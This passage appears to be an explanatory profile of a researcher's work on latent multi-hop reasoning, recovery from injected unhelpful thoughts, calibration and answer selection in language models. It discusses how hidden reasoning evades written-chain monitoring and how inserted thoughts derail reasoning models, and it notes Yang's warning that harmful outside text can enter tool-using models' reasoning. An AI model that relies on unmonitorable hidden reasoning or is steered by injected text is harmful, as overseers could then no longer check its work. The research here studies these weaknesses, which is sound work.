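They measured an exponent of 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for k = 2. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires nearly five times as much data. The exponent stayed the same when they increased the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights. They suggest that reliance on pattern matching may partly explain why Yang found so little benefit from model size in the second hop.

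Training the models to write out the intermediate results slowed the growth in the data they needed. For three-hop tasks, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of symbols required about 3.4 times as much data instead of six.

Writing out the steps did not fully solve a different problem, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. In one task, x₂ affected the answer both through f₁ and directly. The models represented the same intermediate result differently for each value of x₂, and failed on many new combinations even after training on most of the possible inputs.

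The internal states in these experiments sometimes did not correspond to any word in the vocabulary, so a measure like Yang's recall score could miss a bridge entity that the model was using. This supports her view that the 2024 figures may be too low. But random tables are a much harsher test than language, where a model can use the same fact in either hop and rely on regularities other than these swaps.

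### Newer models

The 2024 scores are now out of date. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested newer models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

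No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt chose questions where always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He linked facts that were unlikely to appear together but, unlike SOCRATES, his test did not screen out pairs that might have appeared together in training text. Most of the bridges were numbers or years, so the improvement seems to extend to the kind of question that was hardest in 2024, although the two tests are too different to compare scores directly.

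For the Claude and Gemini figures, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These contain no information about the answer but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The Gemini results are slightly uncertain because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

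*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal workings of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they used such filler. On one task, giving the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%.

Across four kinds of task, the team recovered the intermediate values from the hidden states 82% to 94% of the time by having another language model pick the most likely candidate from a list. When DeepSeek failed to add two facts, such as two atomic numbers, the team could usually still read both numbers from the hidden states, but not their sum. As in Yang's first paper, finding the facts was easier for the model than combining them.

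*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, puts the limit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, and the limit for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at two or three. The post's author suspects that looping, or running a hidden state through the same layers more than once, is especially useful for this kind of reasoning. Looping would give a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Back-patching repaired some of the failures in 2024 in the same way.

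## What does she work on now, and what has she said about AI safety?

Since 2025, Yang has worked mainly on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. She found that reasoning models can usually identify a useless line of thought when asked about it, but often continue it when it appears in their own reasoning. Most of her public comments on AI safety concern this weakness.

Her 2024 experiments had shown that models combine facts far more reliably when they write out the steps. But a model that does this also needs to detect when a step is wrong. Some researchers think this self-checking is a key reason why reasoning models do so well, and call it "meta-cognitive", meaning that the model thinks about its own thinking. Yang set out to measure how well it works.

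### Four kinds of unhelpful thought

Yang is first author on *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, in which she and her colleagues tested four kinds of thought that don't help with the question. A "thought" here is any stretch of a model's written reasoning.

In a question from one of their maths collections, Bill walks half a mile south, three-quarters of a mile east and another half mile south, and the task is to find his straight-line distance from the starting point. He ends up 1 mile south and 0.75 miles east of it, so the answer is 1.25 miles.

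| Kind of thought | Example |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling, such as "Let me break this down step by step", that never mentions Bill |
| Irrelevant | An attempt to work out the energy of particles from a nuclear decay |
| Misdirecting | A solution in which Bill's last half mile is north, so he ends up 0.75 miles away |
| Incorrect | A solution that adds up the three distances and gets 1.75 miles |

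The team really did pair the nuclear decay with this question. The misdirecting and incorrect examples are invented.

Yang and her colleagues wrote 15 rambling thoughts by hand. For irrelevant thoughts, they used reasoning that models had produced for other questions. For misdirecting thoughts, they had OpenAI's o4-mini change each question slightly so that its answer changed, then collected models' reasoning about the new version. The incorrect thoughts came from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, which often made mistakes.

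### Judging a thought and recovering from it

In the judging test, the team gave a model a question and a thought, told it what to look for, and had it answer yes or no. For an irrelevant thought, for example, they asked whether the thought solved the given question or a different one.

In the recovery test, they placed the thought at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue from there. The model could drop the thought and start again. The team compared the model's accuracy with its usual accuracy on the same questions.

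The main models were five versions of R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. The 2,064 questions came from two collections of maths problems, two of science questions and one of programming tasks.

The models were good at judging thoughts, except incorrect ones. In a Bluesky thread about the paper, Yang (2025) puts their accuracy at roughly 90% or more for rambling and irrelevant thoughts, and larger models did better. The models were much worse at spotting a wrong solution than at solving the same question themselves. They were also much better at approving correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, so they may lean towards approval.

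The models recovered poorly from unhelpful thoughts. Without interference, every R1-Distill model averaged more than 70% accuracy. Every kind of unhelpful thought lowered this, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

The most surprising result involved short irrelevant thoughts, which the team made by keeping only the first tenth of a longer one. These were often just a summary of the wrong question and a plan for solving it. After such a thought, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion-parameter one. Smaller models had less of an advantage when the thought was longer, and size made little difference when the irrelevant thought was complete.

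Size is not the only difference between those two models, since DeepSeek built the smaller one on Alibaba's Qwen and the larger one on Meta's Llama. But the team found the same pattern in two other families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. It also appeared when they compared two R1-Distill models that are both based on Qwen. On 66 maths problems that at least one of the two got right within a length limit, the 7-billion model recovered 63 times and the 32-billion model 17 times. (Because of how the team chose these problems, the counts are not general recovery rates.)

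### What happens when a model fails to recover

Yang and her colleagues read 60 of the largest model's responses after short irrelevant thoughts, 30 successful and 30 failed. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when writing its final response, and in five it got the answer by luck.

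In 28 of the 30 failures, the model carried on with the irrelevant problem. In 29, it checked its work at least once, but it was checking a step within the wrong problem. A reader who saw "wait" and "let me double-check" could easily think the self-checking was working.

The team also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to what the model computes next. Whenever one of the two Qwen-based models returned to the right question during its thinking, its attention to the user's question rose sharply. In most cases the rise began before the text gave any sign that something was wrong. Developers might be able to use this signal to detect or encourage recovery, though the team did not try this.

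Adding an instruction to look for mistakes hardly helped the models, changing accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. This instruction was only a general reminder to check, whereas the judging test had told the models exactly which fault to look for. Ending the unhelpful thought with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, raising accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and complete misdirecting thoughts. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy with these thoughts.

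The paper's experiments don't show why larger models did worse. One possible reason is that they are better at continuing whatever text they are given.

The test is also artificial, since a model would not normally start thinking about nuclear decay when asked about Bill's walk. Yang and her colleagues acknowledge this but say they would never have found the weakness by studying only natural mistakes. They could not test OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can't edit those models' thinking. The models they tested are now well behind the best.

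The paper also includes a safety experiment. The smallest models gave the fewest harmful answers in one setting, while larger R1-Distill models did better in another.

### Does a model know when it is wrong?

Yang was the third author of a more encouraging paper, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS conference. Yoon, Kim and colleagues asked models to answer questions and then choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Minjoon Seo was the last author.

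A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence level:

Error = Σ (share of answers at that level) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 95% confident in 80 of them and gets 60 (75%) right. It is 65% confident in the other 20 and gets 13 (65%) right. The error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

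Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill had a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model. The two were about equally accurate, so the improvement did not come from answering more questions correctly.

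To find the cause, the team removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked it again for an answer and a confidence level.

| Reasoning the model could use | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 |
| Without its assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 |
| Also without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 |
| Without that assessment, alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 |
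| None | 69.7% | 0.150 |

Considering alternatives and backtracking mattered most for calibration. When the reasoning contained only the argument for the final answer, the model was no better calibrated than with no reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when the team showed them three examples of this slower style of thinking. But even the reasoning models tended to report high confidence, and R1-Distill rarely reported less than 55%.

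This seems at first to conflict with Yang's own paper. Both papers tested the 32-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill and EXAONE Deep and looked at backtracking. One found that reasoning improved calibration more in larger models, while the other found that larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts.

The two papers probably measure different abilities. Yoon and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer it had reached without interference. To recover, a model must detect that it is answering the wrong question, and its confidence in its solution can be justified even when the problem is the wrong one. Backtracking helps a model compare possible answers, but in the failures Yang reported, the model backtracked only within the irrelevant problem.

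One result in Yang's paper suggests that good calibration doesn't carry over to every task. When R1-Distill 32B judged incorrect thoughts, it gave "no" a probability below 5% or at least 95% in 90% of cases, even though it was often wrong. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would be to insert an unhelpful thought into a model's reasoning and then ask how confident it is. Good calibration in normal use is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence can be trusted once its reasoning has gone wrong.

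### Choosing between answers

Confidence can also help a system choose among several attempts at a problem. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, which Yang co-authored and which appeared in the Findings of the ACL conference in 2026, have a model write several solutions and score each one:

Score = log p(reasoning | question) + log p(answer | question, reasoning)

The system returns the answer with the highest total score. A solution with a reasoning score of −50 and an answer score of −0.2 totals −50.2. It ranks above a solution with scores of −49 and −3, which totals −52, even though the second solution's reasoning was slightly more probable. The method needs no extra training. It tends to favour short solutions because every additional word makes the reasoning score more negative.

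The paper's headline gains are 11.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 9.81 on AIME 2025, two editions of an American mathematics competition. Both figures compare PiCSAR with the average of six attempts by a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. PiCSAR beat the usual alternative, returning the most common answer, by 13.3 and 12.8 points with the same model, but by only 4.1 and 3.3 with the stronger Qwen3-8B. Each edition has 30 questions, so 3.3 points is one question.

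PiCSAR can only choose among the answers a model has already generated. At least one of the R1-Distill model's six attempts was right on 72.2% of the 2024 questions, and PiCSAR scored 61.1%. Leang and colleagues designed it for problems with a definite answer, such as those in maths and science.

### Reasoning without writing every word

Yang still studies hidden reasoning. Besides the work on pattern matching with Chang, she co-authored *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making a model reason in whole sentences without writing them out. The team adapted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict a vector that represents the next sentence. The adapted model can feed that vector straight into the next step and turn only the final one into text.

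| Task | Written steps | Sentence vectors | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.5% | 81.6% | 30% |
| Common sense | 35.7% | 35.5% | 62% |
| School mathematics | 43.4% | 38.3% | 41% |
| Planning with blocks | 84.3% | 80.8% | 51% |

The method saved about half the computation on average but reduced accuracy on mathematics and planning. However, Hwang and colleagues used an idealised signal to determine when the model stopped, and tested only models with fewer than a billion weights.

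Skipping the text also leaves people without written reasoning to check. The team built SentenceLens, a tool that translates the model's intermediate states back into sentences. This partly addresses the concern in Yang's 2024 paper that hidden reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Her public statements on safety

Yang's clearest statement on safety is the Bluesky thread she posted on 13 June 2025. She wrote that the models' ability to re-evaluate their reasoning is "far from true meta-cognitive awareness", and called for improving it to make reasoning models safer and more reliable. She also warned that models such as o1 use tools while they think, which can bring harmful outside text into their reasoning. In the paper, she and her co-authors say they tested only openly available models and deliberately left out details that could help someone attack commercial ones.

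Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) touch on the social effects of AI in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, a position paper arguing that the time is right to train models on a large scale to predict events as well as the best human forecasters. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In tests from summer 2024, expert forecasters scored 0.096 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122.

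Lee and colleagues hope that such models could help with trading, simulations of the future and scientific research. They also warn that predictions can be self-fulfilling, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money. Their other concerns are malicious attacks, how to judge how much to trust a prediction, and how to present predictions to users. According to a footnote, Yang took part only as an adviser, so the paper is weaker evidence of her own views than the thread is.

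She also co-wrote a 2025 paper, which dblp lists as *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, on models whose safety policies developers can customise.

In her Bluesky threads of November 2024 and June 2025, Yang writes about how models reason, how to measure that reasoning properly and how to make it more reliable. She does not discuss catastrophic risk, regulation or how soon AI might surpass people in those threads.
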